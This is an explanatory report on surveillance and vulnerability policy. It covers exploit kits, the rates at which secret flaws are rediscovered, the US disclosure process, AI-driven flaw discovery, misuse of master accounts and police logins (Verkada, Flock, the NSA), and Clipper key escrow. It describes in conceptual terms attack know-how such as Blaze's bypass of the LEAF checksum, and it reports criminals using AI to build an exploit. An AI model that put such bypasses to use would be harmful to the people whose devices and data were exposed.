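An iPhone owner who installs updates promptly is at little risk from Coruna. On 22 January 2024, Apple fixed the newest browser flaw that Coruna exploits, about a year before Google first saw anyone use the kit. Coruna also stops running if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, a setting that switches off some features to make attacks harder, or if the owner is browsing privately. Old exploits can still be profitable for criminals who target large numbers of people, because many people do not update.

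A patch can defeat an exploit chain without fixing every flaw in it, since the attacker needs each exploit to work. But attackers replace the exploits that patches break. The group in Saudi Arabia first used a browser exploit that relied partly on a flaw Apple had fixed in July 2025. Within days Google saw the group add a second one for newer phones, using a flaw that Apple did not fix until December. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026) dates the last of the six fixes to February 2026, so for about three months some of the group's exploits used flaws that Apple had not yet fixed, and updating did not reliably protect its targets.

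Some owners can't or don't want to install the latest system. AppleInsider reports that Apple also issued fixes for much older versions of iOS. After DarkSword appeared on GitHub, the company prepared a patch for people who had chosen to stay on iOS 18 even though their phones could run iOS 26. This was unusual, because Apple normally expects such people to upgrade. Similarly, in May 2017 Microsoft released a fix for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier, only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

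Organisations find it harder than individuals to install updates. A hospital, for example, may depend on a scanner or laboratory machine whose software works only with an old version of Windows, and testing each update first takes staff and money. The British health service's auditors found that the organisations WannaCry infected could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps. That criticism is fair, but the NSA had made no provision for organisations that were slow to act.

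The criminals are also trying to break into iPhones already protected against DarkSword. The software that Roshan and Stein found included a branch for these phones, called GhostWave, and referred to an exploit for iOS 26.3. That exploit was missing from the leaked files, so it is unclear whether it works or even exists.

A patch cannot undo the theft of passwords or a wallet, and the victim may never find out how it happened. Restarting or updating an iPhone can remove DarkSword along with the traces an investigator would need. Apple warns people it believes a spyware customer has targeted, but iVerify's researchers knew of no such warning to any phone they had confirmed was infected with DarkSword or Coruna.

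## How long a secret flaw stays secret

EternalBlue and the other exploits in these cases got out because somebody stole, sold or copied them. But even if an agency makes no mistakes, others can find the same flaw by studying the software, which is called rediscovery. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, sat in the code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other in 2014. An agency can keep a flaw for years at little risk to the public if rediscovery is rare, but NOBUS fails if it is common, even when every custodian is careful.

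Two American teams tried to measure it in 2017, and their answers differed by a factor of two or more.

### RAND's private stockpile

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. They gave the group the pseudonym BUSBY and thought its collection was fairly similar to what a sophisticated state might hold. For each exploit, they looked for signs that an outsider had since published the flaw, whether in a patch, a security advisory, a blog or a book. If they found any, they counted the exploit as dead, even if the outsider had not realised that the bug was a security problem.

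About 40% of the exploits died over the 14 years. An agency would presumably discard dead exploits regularly, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share that died in shorter periods. The median was 5.76% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days. The yearly figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The researchers found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last, though with so few deaths they could easily have missed one.

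The 5.7% figure became the best known, but Ablon and Bogart's survival curve for 127 of the exploits, in the same report, is less reassuring. A quarter were no longer secret within 1.51 years, and half within 5.07 years. At a constant 5.7% a year, it would take almost 12 years for half to reach that point. Reaching it in five years requires a rate of about 13%.

The two calculations use the data differently. The 5.7% is a median across years and includes exploits whose status Ablon and Bogart could not determine, which probably lowers the rate. The survival curve seems the better guide to how long a single flaw will last.

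### Duplicate bug reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records to count the serious flaws that at least two different parties had reported before a patch was released. It found 340 among 2,679, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

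These figures are from the October 2017 revision. The July version put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) reproduced the July abstract, which also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use.

A critic at the security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) then went through the 468 Chrome flaws listed as having duplicates. Most of the duplicates came from Google's automated testing system, which had reported the same crash more than once. The critic thought perhaps 45 were real duplicates, or 1.3% of the Chrome records. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted the error. They also withdrew their claim about government flaws, which they had reached by applying their rates to an outside estimate that the NSA held 50 to 250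 flaws.

For the revision, the team checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and dropped those with only one source. They still counted flaws found by both Google's testing system and an outsider, which is reasonable because an attacker can run similar tools. The critic's 1.3% is probably too low, because it includes only flaws with an official catalogue number. The records also miss some real rediscoveries. For example, OpenSSL's list credits only one of Heartbleed's two finders.

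### Why the estimates differ

Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public discovered flaws that a private group already knew about, while Herr and colleagues measured how often two people reported the same flaw to its maker. The second rate should be higher, because many people hunt for flaws in Chrome and Android for rewards, and some of the flaws they report are easy to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that duplicates were less common among the most severe flaws (16.9%) than in the next tier down (28.1%). An agency's exploits presumably rely on flaws that are harder to find than most.

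The short period of observation, by contrast, tends to make the estimated rediscovery rate too low for flaws kept secret. Few people report a flaw that the maker has already patched, so Herr and colleagues could see rediscoveries only between the first report and the patch, which for some projects is as little as a week. A flaw that an agency keeps secret can stay unpatched for years, giving others much longer to find it.

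Herr and colleagues objected that RAND's sample was small and secret, so nobody else could check it. Practitioners disagreed. CyberSecPolitics argued that 5% a year matched the experience of people who look for flaws professionally, and that 20% would make them suspect the data. But an executive at Exodus, which sells exploits, told Motherboard that their average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

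Neither team could observe the most dangerous case, in which a hostile agency or a criminal finds the flaw and tells nobody. Clary's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (2017) suggests RAND's figure may overstate this risk, because rival agencies have different needs and may look for flaws in quite different software. Ablon and Bogart thought two secretive groups could also find the same flaws at a higher rate than their figure, since both might look for similar flaws with similar methods.

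### The risk to a whole stockpile

Suppose that somebody else has a chance r of finding a particular flaw within a year. The flaw then has a chance of 1 − r of staying secret for one year and (1 − r)^t of staying secret for t years. For n flaws, the chance that all of them stay secret is (1 − r)^(nt), so the chance that somebody rediscovers at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)^(nt)

At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that one flaw stays secret for five years is 0.943⁵, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of rediscovery. For twenty flaws kept for one year, the chance that all stay secret is 0.943²⁰, or about 31%, so there is a 69% chance that someone finds at least one.

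| Annual rate | Where the rate comes from | One flaw, five years | Twenty flaws, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, yearly median | 25% | 69% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 49% | 93% |
| 15% | July 2017 version, low end | 56% | 96% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 71% | 99% |

RAND's survival curve, in which half the exploits are dead after about five years, fits the second row better than the first. The two studies' findings therefore differ less than their headline figures suggest, at least for a single flaw kept for a long time. In a stockpile of twenty flaws, at least one is more likely than not to be rediscovered within a year, even at the lowest rate.

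The formula assumes that all flaws have the same constant rate of discovery and that discoveries are independent. In practice, people who hear of a flaw in one piece of code rush to look for others nearby. In an extreme case, an agency's twenty flaws might be so close together that anyone who found one would find them all. The chance of losing at least one in a year would then fall from 69% to 5.7%, but if the agency lost one, it would lose all twenty. In both cases, it would lose an average of a little over one flaw a year.

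People tend to find the easy flaws first, so a flaw that has already stayed secret for several years will probably stay secret longer than the formula implies, unless a new tool makes hard flaws easy to find.

### How the US government decides

The US government weighs these risks in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose charter it published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw not publicly known is supposed to submit it for review. The NSA administers the process. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five working days to say so, and a board then tries to reach a consensus on whether to tell the maker. The board votes if it can't agree, and an agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.

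The board has ten members: the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and the FBI is part of the Justice Department, so the agencies that use exploits are well represented. Several of the other members focus mainly on the economy or on defending civilian networks.

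The charter lists what they should consider:

- how widely people use the product, and how much damage an attacker could do with the flaw
- how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw or learn of it
- whether the maker can fix it, and whether users will install the fix
- how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work, and whether there is another way to get the same information
- how relations with companies and other countries would suffer if the government's knowledge came out

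If the board decides to keep a flaw, it must reconsider the decision every year.

The charter exempts flaws from the board's review if they are covered by agreements with foreign partners or private companies, or involved in certain sensitive operations. There is also a serious gap, because an agency can avoid review by buying the use of an exploit without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open the iPhone at the centre of its dispute with Apple. It did not buy the technical details, and said that it therefore had nothing to submit.

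The government publishes very little about the results. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, explains that the congressional intelligence committees also receive the number of flaws reviewed and the number excluded from review, but both are classified. An outsider cannot tell whether 39 was nearly all of the flaws reviewed or a small fraction. The intelligence agencies also do not track how many disclosed flaws the makers have fixed, although the public gains nothing from disclosure until the makers fix them.

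### The case for keeping flaws and the case against

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter appeared, argued that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017)).

Ablon and Bogart also argue that fixing one flaw in a program that has many protects its users only slightly, because an attacker can find another. They add that when flaws are few and hard to find, a rival probably won't come across the same one. Clary concluded from their figures that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) might be working properly even if it led to hardly any flaws being disclosed.

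The argument against keeping flaws secret is that so many people use the same software. Even a small chance of rediscovery may be unacceptable for a flaw in every Windows computer. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. Theft adds to the risk, and neither study measured it. It also violates the assumption that each flaw is exposed independently of the others, since a thief with access to a server can take the whole stockpile at once.

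A low rediscovery rate is weaker support for stockpiling than it first appears, because the best-documented damage from retained exploits has come from theft. Keeping a few flaws for important targets is still reasonable, but keeping them for long periods is harder to justify. On RAND's curve, a flaw kept for five years has about an even chance of becoming public, and it can be stolen at any point in that time.

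### What AI does to the rates

The 2017 figures are out of date because they come from a period when people found flaws by reading code or by running programs that feed software random input until it crashes. AI models can now search large amounts of code for flaws that people have overlooked.

In a June 2026 commentary, the security company Xint reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD (Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026)). Xint's team reproduced some of these findings, discovered 12 more zero-days in the same programs, and found a nine-year-old flaw in Linux within an hour. Xint has a commercial interest in the subject, and its team knew where Mythos had already succeeded. But the results show that a flaw's age is no longer a reason to presume it safe.

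Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. According to the group's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, which an intelligence agency would most want to keep secret, made up half of those AI had probably found and 26% of the others.

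Attackers' use of zero-days has risen more slowly, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to eleven in 2026. Google's analysts attribute most of the overall growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public, and attackers may be using AI to develop exploits for these flaws faster. But Google can count only the attacks that somebody detects. In May it identified the first criminal group it believed had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which bypassed the second identity check at login (IT Brew's *What you need to know about Google’s AI exploit discovery*).

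More discoveries do not necessarily mean more rediscoveries, because software may contain so many flaws that two people could each find hundreds without any overlap. But two people who run the same AI model on the same code are likely to get similar results. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that when the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026, he learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. A staff member who handled the reports told him that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, many nearly identical reports follow within days. This is only one flaw, and probably an easy one to find, but the case is hard to reconcile with the old estimates.

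Another example from that spring is less convincing evidence of rediscovery. A researcher had arranged for Linux distributors to keep a serious flaw quiet for five days while they prepared patches, but the details came out within hours. The Decoder attributes this to others who had found the same kind of flaw independently. jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, writes that somebody noticed the fix in Linux's public code and worked out what it was for. If so, the details leaked through the repair process, and the case should not count as rediscovery.

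Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for the period since AI began finding flaws in bulk. AI has fairly clearly raised the rate, but the size of the increase is a guess. If the yearly rate doubled from 13% to 26%, the chance of a flaw staying secret for five years would fall from about 50% to 22%. Rediscoveries would probably also come in clusters, because each new model gives thousands of people the same new ability at once. An agency could get some warning by running every publicly available model on the software whose flaws it is keeping secret. If a model finds one of those flaws, the agency should assume that others have found it too. If none does, that is only weak evidence that the flaws are still secret, since someone else may have a better model or use the same one more skilfully.

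AI should also make it easier for agencies to replace the flaws they give up, which weakens the case for keeping any particular one. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government needs to change how it retains flaws because many more will soon be found. The yearly review looks particularly outdated, since a flaw that was hard to find when the board last met may be easy to find a few months later.

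So far the government has concentrated on getting flaws fixed. It has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (formerly Defense). According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, companies can voluntarily submit flaws that AI has found, and the clearinghouse checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to the software's maker. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Companies may also hesitate to send unpatched flaws to a body run partly by the NSA's parent department. If the government published a count of the duplicates Gold Eagle removes, researchers could use it to make a new estimate of how often different people find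 the same flaw.

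## Master accounts and police logins used by the wrong people

Many monitoring systems have accounts that can see everything the system records. Anyone with the password can log in, without the skill or good AI model needed to find a flaw in well-tested software. The wrong person can use one of these accounts without breaking any cryptography, because the system is working as its makers designed it.

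### Why makers keep such accounts

Companies that run monitoring equipment for others need a way to fix it remotely. One example is Verkada, a Californian company whose security cameras send video over the internet. If a customer complained about badly exposed video, a support worker would run a script that changed the cameras' settings, according to Verkada's *Summary* of a 2021 break-in. Engineers used similar access to track down bugs. Other makers build in a test mode that lets developers run unfinished software that the security checks would otherwise block.

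The number of people with such access tends to grow. When a support worker has to turn a customer away because they can't open the customer's system, the manager hears about it that day, but letting the worker open every customer's system causes no complaints until something goes wrong. Organisations also forget to remove access. CBS News reports that in Minnesota about 20 people kept using the state's driver's licence database after leaving the jobs that entitled them to it. Contractors need accounts too, and in 2026 outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

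### The Verkada breach

In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued Verkada on a referral from the Federal Trade Commission. The department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) describes support accounts with "Super Admin" privileges. Anyone who controlled one could watch more than 150,000 live cameras, open archived video and search for people by their faces. Some of the cameras were in psychiatric hospitals, women's health clinics and prison cells.

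More than 100 employees had this access, including sales staff and interns, according to former employees quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2021). Employees were supposed to give a reason before opening a customer's camera, but Bloomberg reported that the company seldom checked these reasons and that typing a single space was enough (relayed by gamestartup.netlify.app, 2021). ThreatDown's *150,000 Verkada security cameras hacked* reports that Verkada fired three employees in October 2020 for using the company's own system to capture images of female colleagues and sharing them with sexual jokes.

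Verkada had warnings about outsiders as well. In December 2020 an intruder took over one of its servers and used it to attack other websites. Verkada learned of this more than two weeks later from Amazon, which hosted the server. The firm that investigated advised Verkada to stop employees from sharing accounts and to get better at detecting intrusions. In February 2021 a second firm warned about administrator privileges and poor monitoring. The complaint alleges that Verkada had not dealt with known gaps by 8 March, when other intruders got in.

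That group did not need much skill. Verkada had left a customer-support server exposed to the internet, and the server held the administrator credentials that support scripts used. The hackers used those credentials to log in to the website where employees viewed customers' cameras. Fortune (2021) quotes Tillie Kottmann, a Swiss member of the group, telling the Associated Press that they had found valid credentials online, which fits Verkada's version. The hackers then went to the press, and Verkada learned of the break-in when a news organisation asked it for comment.

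Verkada and the government disagree about what the hackers took. Verkada reported that 97 customers were affected and estimated that the hackers viewed at most 4,530 cameras through the support website, for a median of four minutes each. The complaint alleges that they also took password hashes (scrambled versions of stored passwords), but Verkada found no evidence of this. Verkada's logs were too limited to show exactly how much live video the hackers watched. Its highest estimate is only about 3% of the cameras the account could reach, but the account's design did not stop the hackers from viewing the rest. These hackers wanted to make a point, but the account would have given a blackmailer the same access.

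Verkada settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) obliges it to run a security programme for 20 years, with these requirements among others:

- Employees and contractors must log in with a second factor, a further proof of identity besides the password. It has to resist phishing, so codes sent by phone call or text message don't count.
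- Verkada must limit each person's access to what the job needs, and regularly review and document who has what.
- It must log activity on its network and look for anything unusual.
- An outside assessor must examine the first 180 days of the programme and then every two-year period.

Verkada also paid $2.95 million, but the FTC obtained that penalty for unwanted marketing emails. The company paid no fine for the breach.

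### Bypasses inside the product

Verkada responded by disabling all its internal administrator accounts, which it could do from its own offices. A bypass built into a device is harder to remove because every owner has a copy of it.

In 2017 a researcher using the name Montecrypto disclosed a bypass in many cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision. It let an outsider act as any of a camera's users, including the administrator, without a password, and so watch the video or take control of the camera. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 in *Hikvision Cameras* and knew of no public exploits at the time. Hikvision called the flaw "privilege escalation". The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, recalls that people considered this a euphemism for a backdoor. A developer may have written the bypass as a shortcut for testing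 and forgotten it. No public evidence shows that Hikvision kept it for its own use or for the Chinese government.

Hikvision released corrected software in 2017, but a camera can stay in use for years without anyone updating it. The SANS Internet Storm Center recorded what looked like attempts to use the bypass in April 2025, and the UAE Cyber Security Council has warned that attackers are exploiting it. On 5 March 2026, almost nine years after the disclosure, CISA added the bypass to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Inventive HQ. The listing doesn't show how often they have used it or against whom.

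Microsoft's Secure Boot feature checks that each piece of software loaded as a device starts has a valid digital signature, to keep malicious code from taking over before Windows loads. Microsoft made a policy file that switched off this check so that developers could test unsigned software. Threatpost's *Microsoft Mistakenly Leaks Secure Boot Key* reports that the company published the file by accident, and that two researchers calling themselves my123 and slipstream revealed the mistake in August 2016.

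Microsoft had lost a file that it had already signed and that a device would accept from anybody. The researchers called the file a "golden key", although it was not a key, and guarding the secret key was not enough, as with Juniper's routers.

Microsoft struggled to withdraw the file. According to Fortune (2016), the researchers told Microsoft about the problem in March, and the company apparently dismissed it at first but later paid them a reward. In July Microsoft released an update that blocked the affected policies (Microsoft, 2016), but the researchers got around it. In August Microsoft blocked some of its own boot managers, the programs that start Windows. Slipstream doubted that this was enough, and argued that Microsoft could never block all the old boot managers because doing so would disable people's installation discs, recovery partitions and backups.

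The practical danger was limited because an attacker needed administrator rights or the device itself. Microsoft told Threatpost that the technique did not apply to desktop PCs and did not compromise encryption. This seems to conflict with its July bulletin, which covered ordinary versions of Windows 10 and in which Microsoft warned that an attacker could bypass a check protecting BitLocker, its disk encryption. The July update may have fixed the problem on PCs by the time Microsoft made the statement. The bulletin listed no known attacks.

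### Forged emergency requests

Police can get data from a technology company without an account on its systems, by asking for it. US law lets a company hand over customer data without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The company has to decide fast, because a delay could be fatal. Criminals take advantage of this by breaking into a police officer's email account and sending a request from it.

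In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in 2021 in response to forged requests. The chat service Discord had also complied with a forged request. Discord said it had confirmed that the police account was genuine and learned only later that a criminal had taken it over. A call to the police station, on a number Discord had looked up itself, would probably have exposed the fraud.

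Bloomberg later reported that criminals had used data obtained this way to sexually extort women and children. The FBI warned companies in November 2024 that criminals were selling access to government email accounts for sending forged data requests. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and a forger needs only one with a careless officer or poor email security.

### A false account in Google's portal

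Some companies now take police requests through a dedicated website instead of by email. Google's is the Law Enforcement Request System. TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal* explains that Google has to approve users in advance and that an agency email address is not enough.

In September 2025 a criminal group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted a screenshot of what appeared to be a message from Google confirming the group's new account. Google admitted that somebody had created a fraudulent account. It said it had disabled the account and that nobody had used it to make requests or obtain data.

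So the approval check failed, but it is unclear whether the group impersonated a real officer or found a gap in the process. Google's portal also accepts emergency requests, as BeyondMachines' *Google confirms breach of their Law Enforcement Request System, fradulent account created* notes. With a working account, the group could have tried the same fraud without hacking anyone's email. The group also claimed to have entered the FBI's background-check system, but its only public evidence was screenshots, and the FBI declined to comment.

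### Stolen and shared Flock logins

Police officers can directly search the licence-plate network run by the American company Flock Safety, usually without a warrant. To get data from Google, they have to submit a request that somebody can refuse. Flock's roadside cameras record each passing vehicle's plate and appearance, along with the time and location.

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the FTC that Flock reportedly has contracts with more than 5,000 police departments and stores billions of scans a month (Senator Wyden's office, 2025). About three-quarters of its police customers let every other department in the scheme search their cameras. Someone who steals a login from a small-town department can therefore search cameras across the country.

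Flock let customers log in with only a password, although it offered a second factor. Congressional staff searched a database of credentials stolen by malware and found passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. A security researcher also gave them a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum where someone appeared to be selling Flock logins. *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* reports that 404 Media's journalists found government users' logins in similar data. None of this proves that an outsider has searched the network. Some of the passwords may have been out of date, and a second factor may have protected others.

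Flock said that about 3% of its police customers did not use a second factor to log in. Out of 5,000 departments, that is about 150, and an intruder needs only one of their accounts that can search nationally.

Officers also shared logins willingly. In Palos Heights, Illinois, an officer of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration ran searches through a detective's account. The detective confirmed that members of their joint task force commonly used his login. The department turned on the second factor only after a reporter discovered the sharing. Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argue that a compulsory second factor would have forced the detective to approve each login from a new computer. This would have made sharing less convenient and stopped anyone from using the account without his knowledge, but a detective willing to share his account could still have approved the logins.

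### NSA staff who spied on partners

Two-factor authentication does not stop people from misusing their own accounts. In September 2013, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) told Senator Charles Grassley that it knew of 12 proven cases since the start of 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems.

Eight of the cases involved a spouse, a lover or a former partner. One employee found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and intercepted the number's calls, which recorded her husband's voice. Another listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years. A serviceman looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and later testified that he had wanted to practise using the system.

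The letter describes how most of the cases came to light:

| How the agency found out | Cases | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|
| The employee admitted it, often around a polygraph test | 5 | About 7 years |
| Somebody reviewed the audit logs | 4 | Less than a year |
| A woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls | 1 | About 5 years |
| Not explained | 2 | Unclear |

Log review caught the serviceman's queries within four days, much faster than waiting for a confession. But twelve cases are few, and log review could have missed others that nobody confessed to. The letter does not give the number of people who had access, so the total can't be turned into a rate.

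An automatic control also blocked an employee's query of his own home number because it belonged to a person in the United States. When he queried his foreign girlfriend's number, the system returned records of her calls because its rules protected only Americans.

The employees faced modest consequences. Seven of the twelve retired or resigned before the agency could discipline them. The heaviest punishments in the letter went to two members of the military, who were demoted, given 45 days of extra duty and put on half pay for two months.

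### How common misuse is

The best figures come from Minnesota, where auditors could compare misuse with the number of users. In the year to June 2012, more than 11,000 law enforcement staff ran about 3.8 million searches on the state's driver's licence website and looked up over 1.4 million people, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013). State investigations that year found that 88 of these staff, or 0.8%, had misused the data.

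The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor also checked the logs for suspicious patterns. More than half of the users had searched for people who shared their name or surname, or had looked up one sex far more than the other. The finding led to headlines such as MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016).

The true rate is between these figures, and probably much closer to the lower one. The 0.8% is too low because it includes only people whom the state investigated and caught. But the higher figure could include legitimate searches. The average user ran about 345 searches a year, and an officer named Johnson, the most common surname in Minnesota, would stop a few other Johnsons in that time. An officer who investigates mostly male suspects would also look up far more men than women. The auditors called these searches questionable but did not claim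 that they were improper.

Even a low rate of misuse matters when many people have access. If 0.8% of account holders misuse their access each year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of ten will is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 8%. For 100 holders, roughly the number reported at Verkada, the chance is 55%. Support staff may behave better or worse than Minnesota's police, but reducing the number of account holders lowers the risk whatever the rate of misuse.

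Counts for licence-plate readers are more recent but don't give a rate of misuse. Jacobs, in *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras*, summarises a Washington Post review that found at least 50 officers accused of or charged with misuse, often for tracking women they knew. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. Ingraham (2026), in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse*, lists more than 100 incidents, though these include wrongful stops as well as stalking. The Institute for Justice, which compiled the list, campaigns against such abuses. Flock replies that misuse is a small fraction of all searches. That is very likely true, but a single officer can do a lot of harm. In August 2026, police arrested a Kentucky officer accused of using the cameras more than 2,000 times to track a former girlfriend, according to Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police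 cameras to track ex* (2026).

### Which controls work

The evidence is strongest for the second factor. Google researchers reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks on its users' accounts and 76% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied only on a security key, a small device that proves the owner's identity to the website, fell for targeted phishing during the study. These were ordinary Google accounts, but there is no obvious reason police logins would be different. The results support the order's ban on text-message codes at Verkada. A second factor on Verkada's support website would probably have stopped the 2021 hackers, who had only stored credentials.

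Giving each person a named account does little to keep anyone out, but the other controls depend on it. In Palos Heights, the log listed a detective's name for searches that federal agents ran, so anyone reviewing it would have questioned the wrong person.

Of the checks on police searches, requiring officers to state a reason has the worst record. Prosecutors allege that Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee police officer, used Flock to search for his girlfriend's licence plate 124 times and her former partner's 55 times. *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (Urban Milwaukee, 2026) reports that he entered "investigation" as the reason every time. The ACLU of Wisconsin found that the city's police had given that reason more than 1,000 times in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. A case number would be more useful, because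 a reviewer could check whether the plate belonged in that case. Jacobs notes that many places don't require one.

Log review works if somebody does it, but Vodafone Greece could not do it for the taps on its exchanges. Jacobs reports that police departments usually look at Flock's logs only after a complaint. In Milwaukee the complaint came from one of the people Ayala had allegedly tracked, who found the searches on a website that publishes Flock logs. Flock has since removed the officers' names and the plates from the logs it gives out. It has a reasonable motive, because a list of searched plates could tell a criminal that the police are interested, just as a list of wiretap targets would. But the change also prevents anyone from discovering a case like Ayala's in the same way.

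A review's findings depend on what the reviewers look for. RNZ (2025) reported that New Zealand's police audited the first two weeks of January 2025 and found that several employees had opened the file on a colleague's death without a work reason. This check was fairly easy because the auditors could list everyone who had opened one well-known file. The same force overlooked an alert that an officer had set in 2015 to flag any colleague's search for the officer's name. The Independent Police Conduct Authority's *Officer in Central District misuses Police database* (2026) reports that the alert ran until 2025, although the officer had to renew it every two years. The police found out because the officer emailed a colleague to ask about a search.

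Software can flag patterns that a person would miss. Flock now has a feature that flags repeated searches for one vehicle and searches outside an officer's working hours. It would probably have caught 124 searches for the same plate. Minnesota adopted a similar tool after its audit. It also moved police searches onto a secure network with dedicated computers, began random audits and required officers to state a purpose before viewing a photograph. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor listed these changes in an April 2014 update but did not measure whether misuse had fallen.

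Each department decides whether to use Flock's feature. This is a weakness when the offender is in charge, as Peter Williams was at the contractor Trenchant. The officers accused of tracking women include a police chief in Georgia, who made hundreds of searches, and another in Kansas, who resigned. A chief is unlikely to turn on an alarm that would report the chief's own searches, so someone outside the department must be able to read the logs.

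## Designs meant to keep access in the right hands

An outsider who reads the logs can catch a police chief misusing a login, but only after the searches are done. Some designers have tried to build access that the wrong people can't use. The US government made its first big attempt in 1993, with a chip for encrypting telephone calls.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the call. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's laboratories at the time, recalls that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to replace the device's cipher with one that the NSA had designed, on a chip called Clipper. Manufacturers that used Clipper would be exempt from the usual export limits on strong encryption.

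Clipper was a form of key escrow. The chip encrypted each call with an 80-bit session key. Before the call began, it sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The LEAF contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with a "unit key" unique to that chip, and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

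To listen to a call, officers with a warrant would:

- record the call and its LEAF
- use the family key to read the chip's serial number
- send the number to two escrow agencies, each of which would return its share of the unit key
- combine the shares, decrypt the session key and then decrypt the call.

The shares combine by exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If a unit key begins 1011 and the first share begins 0110, the second share begins 1101. Someone who steals only the first share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely. This protects against a thief or a corrupt employee at one agency. The protection ends once the officers combine the shares, because the unit key belongs to the phone rather than to a particular call, and they could in principle use it on every other call that phone encrypted.

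Blaze experimented with a related device that the NSA had lent him, and in 1994 found a way for users to defeat the escrow. A chip would decrypt a call only after receiving a LEAF that looked valid. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the LEAF contained the real session key. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try meaningless LEAFs on their own chip until it accepted one. Calls sent with that LEAF would still be encrypted with the NSA's strong cipher, but the LEAF would be useless to police who recorded it.

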